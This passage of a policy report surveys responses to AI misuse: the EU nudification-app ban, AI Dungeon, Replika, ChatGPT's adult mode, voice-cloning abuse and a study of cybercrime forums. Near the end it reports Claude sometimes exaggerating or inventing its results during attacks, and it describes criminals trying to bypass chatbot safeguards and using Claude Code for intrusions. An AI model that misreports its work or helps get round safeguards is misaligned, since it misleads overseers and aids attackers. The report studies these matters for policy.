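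The maximum fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A nudification site that takes in €2 million a year would therefore risk a fine of at most €140,000. An order to leave the market is a greater threat to such sites, if an authority can enforce it.

### The first days

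*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported on 2 December that nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including 6.3 million from the EU. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the only site that appeared to have been taken down was subject to Estonian law, and that Green MEPs had commissioned the research.

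Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid undressing a real person. None rejected it because of its content. Eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude for free. The test did not produce illegal material, because the woman in the picture did not exist. Sites could also claim that their checks only react to real people, although the main safeguard Mantzarlis found was asking users to confirm that they had consent. He suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites process pictures or create a legal way to test the sites with photographs that people donate.

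The first-day count shows that the deadline alone did not lead most of these sites to leave, but it reveals little about the effect of enforcement, which had hardly begun. In Australia, three sites with a combined 100,000 monthly visits from the country did withdraw in November 2025 after the online safety regulator warned them, according to Al Jazeera's *Australia clamps downs on ‘nudify’ sites used for AI-generated child abuse* (2025).

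National authorities will do much of the enforcing, and not all are ready. Germany's network regulator has more than 40 new posts for its AI work, but Ireland's AI office is only five months old. Austria had not named an authority, according to the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026). The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and the Commission has the same powers over AI built into very large platforms. The Commission therefore supervises Grok on X, while national regulators supervise most small nudification sites.

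On the same day, the Commission used the DSA to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they were doing to keep illegal apps from spreading (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). Meta has sued one app's maker for advertising on its platforms, but Mantzarlis still found ads there for the company behind one of the ten sites.

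### Which technologies the ban reaches

*Whack-a-Mole* divides the technologies behind AI-made NCII into 11 categories with five roles. Comparing them with the regulation shows that the ban mainly applies to the first role:

| Role | Technologies | Reach of the EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, AI models, apps and other interfaces | Direct for apps and chatbots; limited for models; none for datasets by themselves |
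| Distribution | Sites and platforms that carry the images | None; the DSA and criminal law apply |
| Discovery | Deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores | None; the DSA applies to the largest services |
| Infrastructure | Sites that host models and code; web hosting, sign-in and similar services | Unclear for sites that run models; none for the rest |
| Payment | Card companies and other processors | None |

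The services outside the ban may be the easiest to act against. Indicator's earlier audit found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of 85 nudification sites, and that 53 let users sign in with a Google account. These large companies have offices in Europe, whereas a site's owner may be anonymous and abroad. MrDeepFakes closed after losing a single service provider. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) calls for the EU to require app stores, payment firms, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. It also calls for the EU to cover "gateway" sites, which put a public figure's biography and portrait next to a link to a nudification app.

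Sites that host models are a harder case. Hugging Face lets people publish small applications, called Spaces, that run a model in the browser. The research group AI Forensics found that only 3 per cent of the Spaces it audited moderated their output. A Space is itself a working AI system, so a person who publishes one without safeguards may be breaking the law. It is less clear whether Hugging Face would also be responsible. Removing an app still leaves the underlying model available, and The Next Web argues that a ban on apps therefore misses the problem. Two of the sites Mantzarlis examined sent photographs to a model labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

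### Whether to ban tools

The main argument for banning the tools is that removing an image comes too late, because the victim has to find it first and other people may have copied it by then. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act relies on the victim in this way, as does an Italian law of October 2025, under which the authorities act only after the victim complains. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German organisation that studies automated systems, argued before the ban that criminal law varies widely across the EU and that the AI Act could hold the companies behind the tools accountable.

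In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched for 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU and found 138 of the women (one in 14) and nine of the men (one in 500) in or associated with deepfake pornography. Exposure was no lower in countries with laws on deepfakes. He blames poor enforcement, but a comparison at one point in time cannot establish that. Countries with more deepfakes may have been quicker to pass laws, which would hide any benefit from the laws.

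"Associated with" also covers much more than fake nudes. In the later study of the European Parliament, Shultz and colleagues counted 46 women MEPs, or one in six, as "associated". Only eight MEPs, all women (about one woman in 35), appeared in manipulated sexual pictures that were still online. Most of the others were named on gateway pages or in search results that might lead to nothing. Gateway pages still support the case for banning tools, because there is no image to remove until a visitor makes one.

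Banning tools should also deter casual users most, since many of those responsible for school cases used an app because it was easy. If a ban removed the tools from app stores and search results, some of these users would probably give up and others would look for another tool. Nobody has yet measured how many would do each.

Critics worry that the rules are vague. In comments published by the Council of the European Union (2026), Ireland supported the ban but called for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. A small developer cannot easily know in advance which safeguards a regulator will consider reasonable, and may block lawful nudity to be safe. American states have tried clearer but narrower rules. Tennessee bans technology "designed for the purpose" of making such material, a definition that would probably not have covered Grok. In May 2026 Minnesota barred anyone who controls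 a website or app from letting users nudify pictures. That law covers general-purpose chatbots but not the models themselves. Of the 63 state laws that *Whack-a-Mole* reviewed before Minnesota's, only five explicitly dealt with technology companies.

General-purpose systems raise a further difficulty because the ability to draw nudes also has lawful uses, including in medicine. AlgorithmWatch supports action against the tools but warned against making open-source developers liable for every misuse of their models by others, which it feared would favour a few large companies. The regulation partly addresses this concern. It does not forbid developers to build the capability, and what they must do about later misuse depends partly on whether they released the model as open source. According to Köver, someone who removes a model's safeguards becomes responsible for the altered version. This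 is fair to the original developer, but regulators must then find an individual who may have uploaded the model under a false name.

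## Erotic role-play, companion chatbots and ChatGPT's adult mode

Unlike a fake nude, which harms the person it depicts, an erotic story that an adult writes with a chatbot about invented characters exposes nobody and usually breaks no law. Many people still consider the practice embarrassing or unhealthy, and most large AI companies have avoided it. The main worries are that users will become dependent on the chatbot and that children will get access to it.

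People mostly have erotic chats with language models through role-play, in which the user and the model take turns writing for characters. Companion chatbots, which people use mainly for friendship, romance or role-play, can play the same character for months or years. Three companies' decisions about erotic chat are fairly well documented: Latitude's in 2021, Luka's in 2023, and OpenAI's in 2025 and 2026.

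### AI Dungeon

Latitude, a start-up in Utah, released the game AI Dungeon in December 2019. The player types what a character does, and a language model writes what happens next. The game attracted 100,000 players in its first month, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Some soon found that it was good at writing sexual stories. Others complained that it brought up sex unprompted, for example when they tried to mount a dragon.

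In July 2020 the game began using GPT-3, a much stronger model that OpenAI had just started selling access to. OpenAI required most customers to filter out sexual content but exempted Latitude.

The best estimate of how many stories were sexual comes from a player who found a security flaw that exposed everyone's stories. He downloaded several hundred thousand from four days in April 2021 and searched 188,000 of them. About 31 per cent contained words that suggested explicit sex. A word search misjudges some stories, and it counts stories where the model introduced the sex. Even so, erotic use was common in one of the first popular products built on a large language model.

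That same month, OpenAI said a new monitoring system had found AI Dungeon players generating stories about sex with children, and it told Latitude to act immediately. *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude's own account, explains that the company could adopt OpenAI's filters or quickly build its own. Latitude built its own because OpenAI's would have blocked all sex and the fantasy violence that adventure games depend on.

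The resulting filter worked badly. Players reported that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" triggered a warning, and the software banned some people by mistake. Staff also read private stories that it had flagged. Many players who accepted the rule about children were angry that employees might read their lawful sexual fiction.

The model also wrote some of the forbidden text itself, so Latitude had banned some players for passages they didn't write. Players discovered unsafe material in the data that Latitude had used for fine-tuning. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI had trained the underlying model on unsafe material too.

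Latitude stopped reading private stories in August 2021. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes a new arrangement with OpenAI that reduced false alarms. Latitude began using its own models to answer requests that OpenAI's filter rejected, so players could continue. It later changed its main AI supplier. By then some players had moved to NovelAI, a rival that opened in June 2021, ran on an open-weight model and encrypted its users' stories.

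The dispute had a longer effect on OpenAI. Steven Adler, who led product safety there at the time, described it in a New York Times opinion piece, reprinted as DT Next's *Moral hazard*. He recalls that the company debated for months and then prohibited erotic uses of its models. He says OpenAI was worried about how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, not about erotica itself, and that it had no good tools for managing that attachment.

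Few of the other cases have an insider's explanation of why a firm changed a rule. But Adler wrote more than four years later, when attachment to chatbots was in the news, whereas OpenAI's public statements in 2021 were about children. OpenAI was already filtering sexual content for most customers, so it would probably have been cautious even without AI Dungeon. The game's players seem to have led it to replace a filter that allowed exceptions with a general ban. ChatGPT launched with that ban in November 2022, and hundreds of millions of people who had never heard of AI Dungeon got a chatbot that refused to write erotica.

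### Replika

The San Francisco company Luka launched the companion chatbot Replika in 2017. Users can set it up as a friend, a mentor or a romantic partner, and roughly half chose a romantic partner, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026). Luka sold erotic role-play as part of a paid subscription.

On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing the data of users in Italy, for reasons set out in Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023). Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and it did not block people who said they were under age. App store reviewers complained of sexually inappropriate replies. The Garante also thought that an app designed to affect people's moods could increase the risks to emotionally vulnerable users.

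Luka complied with the order by blocking Italy, but that month it also removed erotic role-play for users elsewhere. The order may have prompted that change, though it did not require Luka to remove erotic chat for adults.

Many users reacted as if they had lost a person. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School used the removal as a natural experiment, comparing posts on Replika's Reddit forum before and after it. The share of posts about mental health rose from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent. In their surveys and experiments, users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. Users who felt that the update had replaced their companion with a different one mourned more.

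*Alignment Is Not Enough* calls the rise in posts the first causal evidence that changing an app can harm mental health, which is a little too strong. People who post on a forum are probably more attached to their companions than other users are, and a post that mentions mental health is not a diagnosis. Some of the posts may have been from users offering one another help. The experiments make the explanation more convincing, but they measured how people felt about losing a companion, not whether they became ill.

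Users were already attached to Replika before the update. *Alignment Is Not Enough* summarises a study in which Laestadius and colleagues read 582 Reddit posts about the chatbot from 2017 to 2021. Some users believed that Replika had needs they had to look after, and some had told it secrets they had told no one else.

Early users won back sexual conversations in March 2023, when Luka partly reversed the removal. Luka told the Garante that the feature was again open to people who had been active users on 1 February, but not to anyone who joined later. For Italy, it promised a paid version with romantic but no sexual content, and argued that the payment card would help confirm the user's age, as adult websites had argued in the 1990s.

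The age checks that followed were weak. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) found that someone Replika had turned away could register again with a private browser window and a different email address, even a nonexistent one. A child who had lied about their age could later enter their real date of birth and keep using the app. The Garante fined Luka €5 million.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

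OpenAI began relaxing its written rules before it publicly promised an adult mode. Users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode", and Altman agreed with the idea in December 2024, according to TechYes. In February 2025, OpenAI changed its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* quotes the new version as prohibiting only sexual content involving minors. But the spec permitted erotica only in appropriate contexts, and ChatGPT kept refusing much of it. A user later complained about the refusals in *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a post on the company's forum.

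In August 2025 Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI had tried to resist adding products that could "juice growth or revenue" but did not fit its aims (Fortune, 2025). That month OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and some users protested that they had lost a friend or a partner. Almost 6,000 people signed a petition, and OpenAI brought the old model back. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, quotes an analyst who thought the promise of an adult mode was partly a signal to such users. But the protesters had mainly asked for a familiar personality, and many may have had no interest in erotica.

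On 14 October 2025, Altman promised on X that OpenAI would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December, 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* reports. He wrote that ChatGPT had been "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and that this had made it less useful to people without mental health problems. He had not warned his staff, and OpenAI had introduced a council of eight outside experts on wellbeing and AI only hours earlier.

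OpenAI missed the December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again without setting a new date, saying that it had higher priorities and that "getting the experience right will take more time" (TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*).

The planned feature was text-only. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* quotes a spokesperson distinguishing smut from pornography. The text-only limit would have prevented the feature from generating fake nude images, but it did not satisfy critics inside and around the company.

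OpenAI's wellbeing council unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Its members expected some users to become unhealthily dependent and minors to get access. One pointed to people who had killed themselves after forming a close bond with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI might build a "sexy suicide coach". Employees worried about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of real relationships.

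Engineers also had trouble building adult mode. They had trained the models to avoid sex, and when they added sexual material to the training data, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality. Latitude had similar trouble getting a model to write one kind of sexual story and reliably avoid another.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) cites two people who told the Financial Times that some investors saw a "relatively small upside" in adult mode and a risk to the company's reputation. The Next Web thinks this objection may have been decisive.

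The Financial Times reported in late March that OpenAI had shelved ChatGPT's adult mode indefinitely. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. That same week it closed its video app, Sora, to concentrate on its main business, so it might have dropped the adult mode even with fewer objections. In September 2026 the mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

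### How common role-play is

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for role-play vary widely. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers and outside economists, used software to sort about 1.1 million conversations by topic. It found that games and role-play made up 0.4 per cent of messages, and relationships and personal reflection another 1.9 per cent. Anthropic likewise reported in June 2025 that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 per cent of conversations with its model Claude.

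*State of AI*, a December 2025 study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave a very different figure. It found that role-play accounted for about 52 per cent of the text that open-weight models processed through OpenRouter, which gives customers access to hundreds of models through one account.

Most of the gap comes from who uses each service. ChatGPT's users include office workers, students and people looking for a recipe, while OpenRouter's are mainly developers and hobbyists. The 52 per cent also covers only open-weight models, which processed about a third of all the text on OpenRouter by late 2025. Role-play on those models therefore made up roughly 17 per cent of everything on the service, not counting any role-play on closed models.

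The studies also count different things. Chatterji and colleagues counted messages, while OpenRouter counted tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A language model does not remember a conversation, so the software sends it the earlier text again with each new message. Suppose every exchange adds 300 tokens. A role-play of 100 exchanges then uses

300 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 300 × 5,050 = 1,515,000 tokens,

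whereas 100 unrelated questions of the same length use 30,000. Both would be 100 messages in the ChatGPT study, but the role-play counts for about 50 times as much in tokens. The real difference is smaller, because many programs drop the oldest text, and long programming sessions use a lot of tokens for the same reason.

ChatGPT's rules also lower its figure, because people who want erotic role-play have reason to use a service that allows it. A low share on ChatGPT therefore does not show that few people want it. The study also excluded users who said they were under 18.

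Not all role-play is erotic. OpenRouter's classifier put about 15 per cent of the role-play text on open-weight models in an "adult" category and most of the rest under games. That would make erotica about 8 per cent of the text these models processed. The true share is probably higher, since the classifier may have put some erotic role-play under games.

The figures suggest that erotic users made up a large part of the audience for early text generators and now make up a tiny part of the audience for mainstream chatbots, though their numbers have probably grown. ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, and 0.4 per cent of that is 72 million. Coopersmith found the same pattern in earlier technologies, where pornography's share fell as other users arrived.

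### Lawsuits and limits for teenagers

The largest recent changes to chatbots' defaults concern teenagers, and lawsuits over deaths explain them better than demand for erotica does. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths.

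Within weeks of the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI announced parental controls and a system for predicting users' ages. The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) attributes the age checks to lawsuits by teenagers' families. With advice from more than 170 clinicians, the company retrained ChatGPT to recognise signs of distress and direct people to help. In OpenAI's own tests, the retrained model gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer unsatisfactory replies.

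ChatGPT's age prediction, which began in January 2026, estimates from a person's behaviour whether they are under 18. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT treats them as a minor. Adults wrongly treated as minors can prove their age with a selfie, according to TestingCatalog. In August, OpenAI moved everyone it believes to be a teenager into a separate version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) states that this version should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

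Those limits may not work well yet. In October, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media, a child safety group, had tested the teenage version and called it an unacceptable risk. The group found failures in five areas.

Other companies went further. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, and Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026.

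California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was among the first laws on companion chatbots. It requires operators to:

- tell users that they are talking to software, if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- have and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts
- remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours
- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct

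Anyone injured by a violation of the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, such as keeping up a relationship over many conversations, so it may cover ChatGPT as well as Replika. New York has required companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts since November 2025.

California's governor signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, the day before Altman promised erotica, so the promise cannot have caused it. The law does not restrict erotic conversations between adults and chatbots. Its sponsors relied heavily on the deaths of teenagers in arguing for it, and Garcia campaigned for it.

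Sexual content still played some part in these measures. Garcia's lawsuit alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had sexual conversations with her son, and in August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Neither case involved adults seeking erotica, but companies that tolerate erotic chat for adults without checking ages make such failures more likely. The Raine case did not depend on sexual content. Even without users seeking erotica, OpenAI would very probably have introduced much the same crisis responses and parental controls. It might have felt less need to distinguish adults from minors so precisely, because it wanted age prediction partly to offer adults more freedom.

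### Adult freedom and dependence

Altman defended the adult mode by saying that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults" and is not "the elected moral police of the world". Adults can already buy erotic novels, and a text about invented people has no victim. On this view, a company that refuses everyone because some users are vulnerable restricts a large majority to protect a minority it could try to help in other ways.

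Critics reply that a novel does not answer back, adapt to its reader or stay available all night. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, even though it mostly refused to act as a lover. Adults are also at risk. Adler mentions a 35-year-old man who died after losing a ChatGPT persona that he called his "beloved".

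There is little direct evidence on whether erotic chat makes dependence worse. In a four-week experiment, Fang and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 adults to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT. People who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Participants assigned to personal conversations became slightly lonelier but tended to be less dependent than those who talked about whatever they liked. The experiment did not test erotica. It was therefore reasonable for OpenAI to want more research, though it had made its promise before doing any.

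Imperfect age checks are a more concrete objection. At one point OpenAI's system mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults. With around 100 million minors using ChatGPT each week,

minors classed as adults = 0.12 × 100 million = 12 million.

Any minor whom OpenAI's system mistook for an adult might have been able to get erotica, though not all would have looked for it. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that its system met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. The company could let fewer minors through by requiring stronger signs that a user is an adult, but the system would then mistake more adults for minors. If ChatGPT has 800 million adult users, each extra percentage point of error puts 8 million of them in the teenage version until they prove their age. Requiring identification from everyone who wants erotica would be more accurate, but it would create a record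 of who had asked for it, and critics of age checks on pornography sites already object to such records.

Replika's experience supports both sides. People can become deeply attached to an erotic companion, which is a reason to hesitate before offering one to hundreds of millions of people. Removing one can also cause distress, so a company cannot simply try the feature and withdraw it if the results are bad. But when OpenAI declines to offer erotica, people who want it can still use xAI's Grok, which introduced a sexualised companion called Ani in 2025, or run an open-weight model at home, where nobody will check their age or notice if they are in danger.

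## Criminal use of language models and cloned voices

OpenAI shelved ChatGPT's adult mode partly because its advisers expected harm. Anthropic also acted early in 2026, when it restricted a model with strong hacking skills before criminals could use it. ElevenLabs restricted voice cloning in 2023 only after people had abused it. Companies that act early have to forecast what criminals will do, so it matters how quickly criminals have adopted language models so far.

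### ElevenLabs and the 4chan clips

In January 2023 the start-up ElevenLabs released a test version of a tool that could imitate a person's voice from about a minute of recorded speech and read any text aloud in that voice. According to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023), the company had developed the technology to dub films, audiobooks and games in other languages while keeping the speaker's voice. Cloning was free, and users did not have to identify themselves.

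On 29 January, members of 4chan posted clips in which celebrities seemed to say hateful things. In one, the actress Emma Watson appeared to read from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. The next day, ElevenLabs acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases". According to Vice's *AI-Generated Voice Firm Clamps Down After 4chan Makes Celebrity Voices for Abuse* (2023), the company was considering whether to require payment details, require full identification or check every cloning request by hand.

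ElevenLabs chose the mildest of these. By 1 February it had announced the following changes, which PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used to make celebrities* describes:

- Only paying customers could clone a voice. Free users could still have text read out in ready-made voices.
- ElevenLabs would ban accounts that broke its rules on harmful content.
- A public tool would let anyone check whether a clip came from ElevenLabs.

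ElevenLabs said it had always been able to trace a clip to an account, but the malicious clips had come from "free anonymous accounts". It admitted that payment details would not always prevent abuse but argued, as quoted by TweakTown, that they would make users "less anonymous and force them to think twice". Customers still did not have to prove that the person they were cloning had agreed. The company suggested that it might make people read out a set text, but did not do so at the time.

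ElevenLabs promised the checking tool for the following week but did not release it until June. The company said the tool was over 99 per cent accurate on unaltered clips and over 90 per cent accurate on compressed clips or clips with added echo, but less accurate after further editing. The tool could not recognise audio made with other companies' software.

The 4chan members clearly changed a default, because ElevenLabs started charging for cloning within days and gave the abuse as its reason. They were early users and probably few, since the company said that people were overwhelmingly using the tool for good purposes. ElevenLabs might have started charging anyway, but there is no sign that it planned to do so that week.

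Fraudsters had used cloned voices years before the 4chan members did, but with less effect on the rules. In a letter on the website of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan cites press reports of two cases. In 2019 a manager at a British energy company sent more than $240,000 abroad after hearing what he took to be his boss's voice, and in 2020 a bank manager approved $35 million in transfers for a similar reason. Both cases were public when ElevenLabs launched its tool without requiring payment. Unlike fraudsters, who try to stay hidden, the 4chan members wanted an audience, and the attention they got embarrassed the company.

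### The Biden robocall

Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of residents received an automated call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) reports that the voice-fraud detection company Pindrop traced the audio to ElevenLabs' software. ElevenLabs' rules had not prevented the call, but the company then suspended the user's account.

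On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them. The FCC had begun an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls the previous November. The Biden call probably sped up the ruling, but the FCC might well have reached the same view without the call. It was interpreting an old law, as FinCEN did with bitcoin.

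The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million for falsifying the number the calls appeared to come from, not for using a cloned voice. A jury acquitted him of state criminal charges in June 2025. The FCC's ruling applies to people who make calls and places no duty on companies that sell cloned voices.

ElevenLabs tightened its rules again with "no-go voices", a safeguard it announced in a post about the 2024 elections. The safeguard was meant to stop users from cloning the voices of candidates for president or prime minister, starting with those in the United States and Britain. ElevenLabs later extended it to celebrities and other public figures. It does little to protect private people, whose voices fraudsters use to deceive their relatives.

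### Other companies' consent checks

Two years after the 4chan clips, ElevenLabs' payment rule had not become an industry norm. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the six, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. These four only asked customers to confirm, by ticking a box or making a similar statement, that they had the right to use the voice. ElevenLabs was one of the few that charged for cloning, but Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* points out that its $5 fee was not much of a barrier.

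Descript and Resemble AI had stronger checks. Descript made customers record a statement of consent, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), although Consumer Reports found that people could easily get round this. In 2024 the news outlet Proof examined eight cloning services and found that most made little or no attempt to confirm consent. The industry's usual practice was therefore to forbid cloning without consent but let customers tick a box claiming they had it.

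ElevenLabs told Consumer Reports that it also screened customers, blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures and attached signed data showing where a clip came from. In November 2026, ElevenLabs' *Safety* page promised a technical check only for Professional Voice Cloning, its more advanced service. The company has also added a hidden watermark to its audio using Google's SynthID system (Sood, 2026, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID*). Watermarks can help a journalist or the police identify a clip, but they do little for a grandparent who has to decide during a phone call whether to send bail money.

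Some larger companies had restricted their voice-cloning tools before anyone abused them. OpenAI showed Voice Engine in March 2024 but let only a few partners use it, and Microsoft also held back its cloning technology. Both companies still had these restrictions in place a year later, according to Biometric Update. The restrictions kept fraudsters from using those tools, but people could buy a cloned voice elsewhere for a few dollars. A company that restricts its product alone can therefore protect the public only if that product is much better than what others sell.

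Pressure for a common rule continued in 2026. In April, Hassan asked ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED how they confirmed consent and how many attempts at unauthorised cloning they had detected. ElevenLabs told Axios that it had "a comprehensive set of safeguards" (*Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026). In July, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked federal and state authorities to investigate Speechify. It alleged that Speechify still relied on a ticked box, that another check did not work, and that testers could clone Biden's voice and recreate the New Hampshire message. These are one side's allegations, but they suggest that the weaknesses Consumer Reports found had lasted more than a year.

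It is hard to say how much fraud involves cloned voices. The FBI counted $893 million in losses to AI-related scams in 2025. People over 60 alone reported losing more than $7.7 billion to all kinds of fraud that year, according to FBI figures in the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). The share of reported losses that involved AI was therefore at most

0.893 / 7.7 = 0.116, or about 12 per cent.

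The true share could be higher, because victims may not know that a voice was fake. The share for cloned voices alone could be lower, because the FBI's figure includes other uses of AI. Evidence of AI use can be weak even in court cases. Hassan's letter describes a man who went to prison for stealing about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. The evidence it cites for AI is the victims' accounts of what they heard.

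### What cybercrime forums used AI for

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied whether criminals were adopting language models. They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts and messages from hacking and fraud communities, for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". They found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 10 December 2025. Many were not about AI, because words like "model" have other meanings.

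The researchers analysed about 3,200 threads closely. They chose 600 by random sampling, half of them from the whole collection and half spread across topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 as being about "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program in ordinary words and an AI writes it. Roughly 80 per cent of those picks were relevant, so the number of threads about vibe coding was about

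0.8 × 2,603 = 2,100, or 2 per cent of the 97,895.

This figure is rough, since the model may have missed some. It also covers only coding, and other uses of AI were more common in the random samples. One researcher read over 20,000 further discussions for context.

Forum members were interested from the start. In early 2023 sellers began advertising "dark AI", chatbots that supposedly had no safeguards and would help with any crime. Many members asked for free access, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners learned from these chatbots or used them to make working tools. The apparent makers of one of the well-known chatbots admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Discussion of dark AI declined from early 2024.

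Members also tried to bypass the safeguards of ordinary chatbots. After late 2024 they complained that methods that worked were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. Some turned to open-weight models, which nobody can update to block them, but found these slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues concluded that safeguards make large-scale misuse more expensive even when individuals can get past them. The researchers are openly sceptical of the AI industry, so they had no obvious motive to find that its safeguards worked.

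AI coding tools most helped people who could already program, who used them to find errors or write routine code, often for lawful jobs and hobbies. Beginners gained little, because they could already buy or download ready-made criminal software, and they still needed some skill to notice when the AI's code was wrong. Writing code had not been the main obstacle for most of them. Cybercrime businesses spend much of their effort on administration, dealing with customers and cashing out, and the researchers found almost no discussion of using AI agents for this work.

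AI was more useful in schemes that make many attempts and earn a little from each. Members used it to fill websites with text that attracts advertising, write e-books, run social media accounts and produce messages and pictures for romance scams. These schemes still took a lot of human work. Some romance scammers thought they were losing victims to companion chatbots, and members who ran advertising websites complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors. In 2023, one seller offered fake nudes of "any girl" for a dollar each. Hughes and colleagues consider this kind of harassment a more urgent problem than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime.

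Many members worried that AI would make them forget how to program and leave them with software they didn't understand well enough to repair. They also worried that it was flooding the forums with dull posts. By the second half of 2025, members were increasingly anxious about losing lawful programming work to AI. Hughes and colleagues suggest that lay-offs could push skilled programmers into crime, and that this might eventually matter more than criminals' own use of AI.

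The study contrasts two possible futures. In one, AI agents do most of a criminal gang's work, so one person can run the whole business. In the other, chatbots make coding somewhat easier but leave the business as it was. The findings were closer to the second, and even that may overstate the change. The researchers' main advice to governments and companies was "don't panic".

However, the forums they studied are open to anyone, so the study provides little evidence about private groups, organised crime or government hackers. People with a profitable method also have a reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues answer that if AI had made crime much easier, someone would have sold tools or guides on the forums. That is a good argument about beginners, who buy such guides, but a weaker one about a skilled group that doesn't need to sell anything.

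Forum members were therefore early users of language models but not an important part of the market. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users within about two months of its launch, and the criminals among them were mostly adapting a product made for the general public. Drug buyers on Silk Road, by contrast, were among the main people spending bitcoin.

### AI companies' threat reports

In August 2025 Anthropic reported a more serious case, in which a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. That November it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the November attacks, but said Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented its results.

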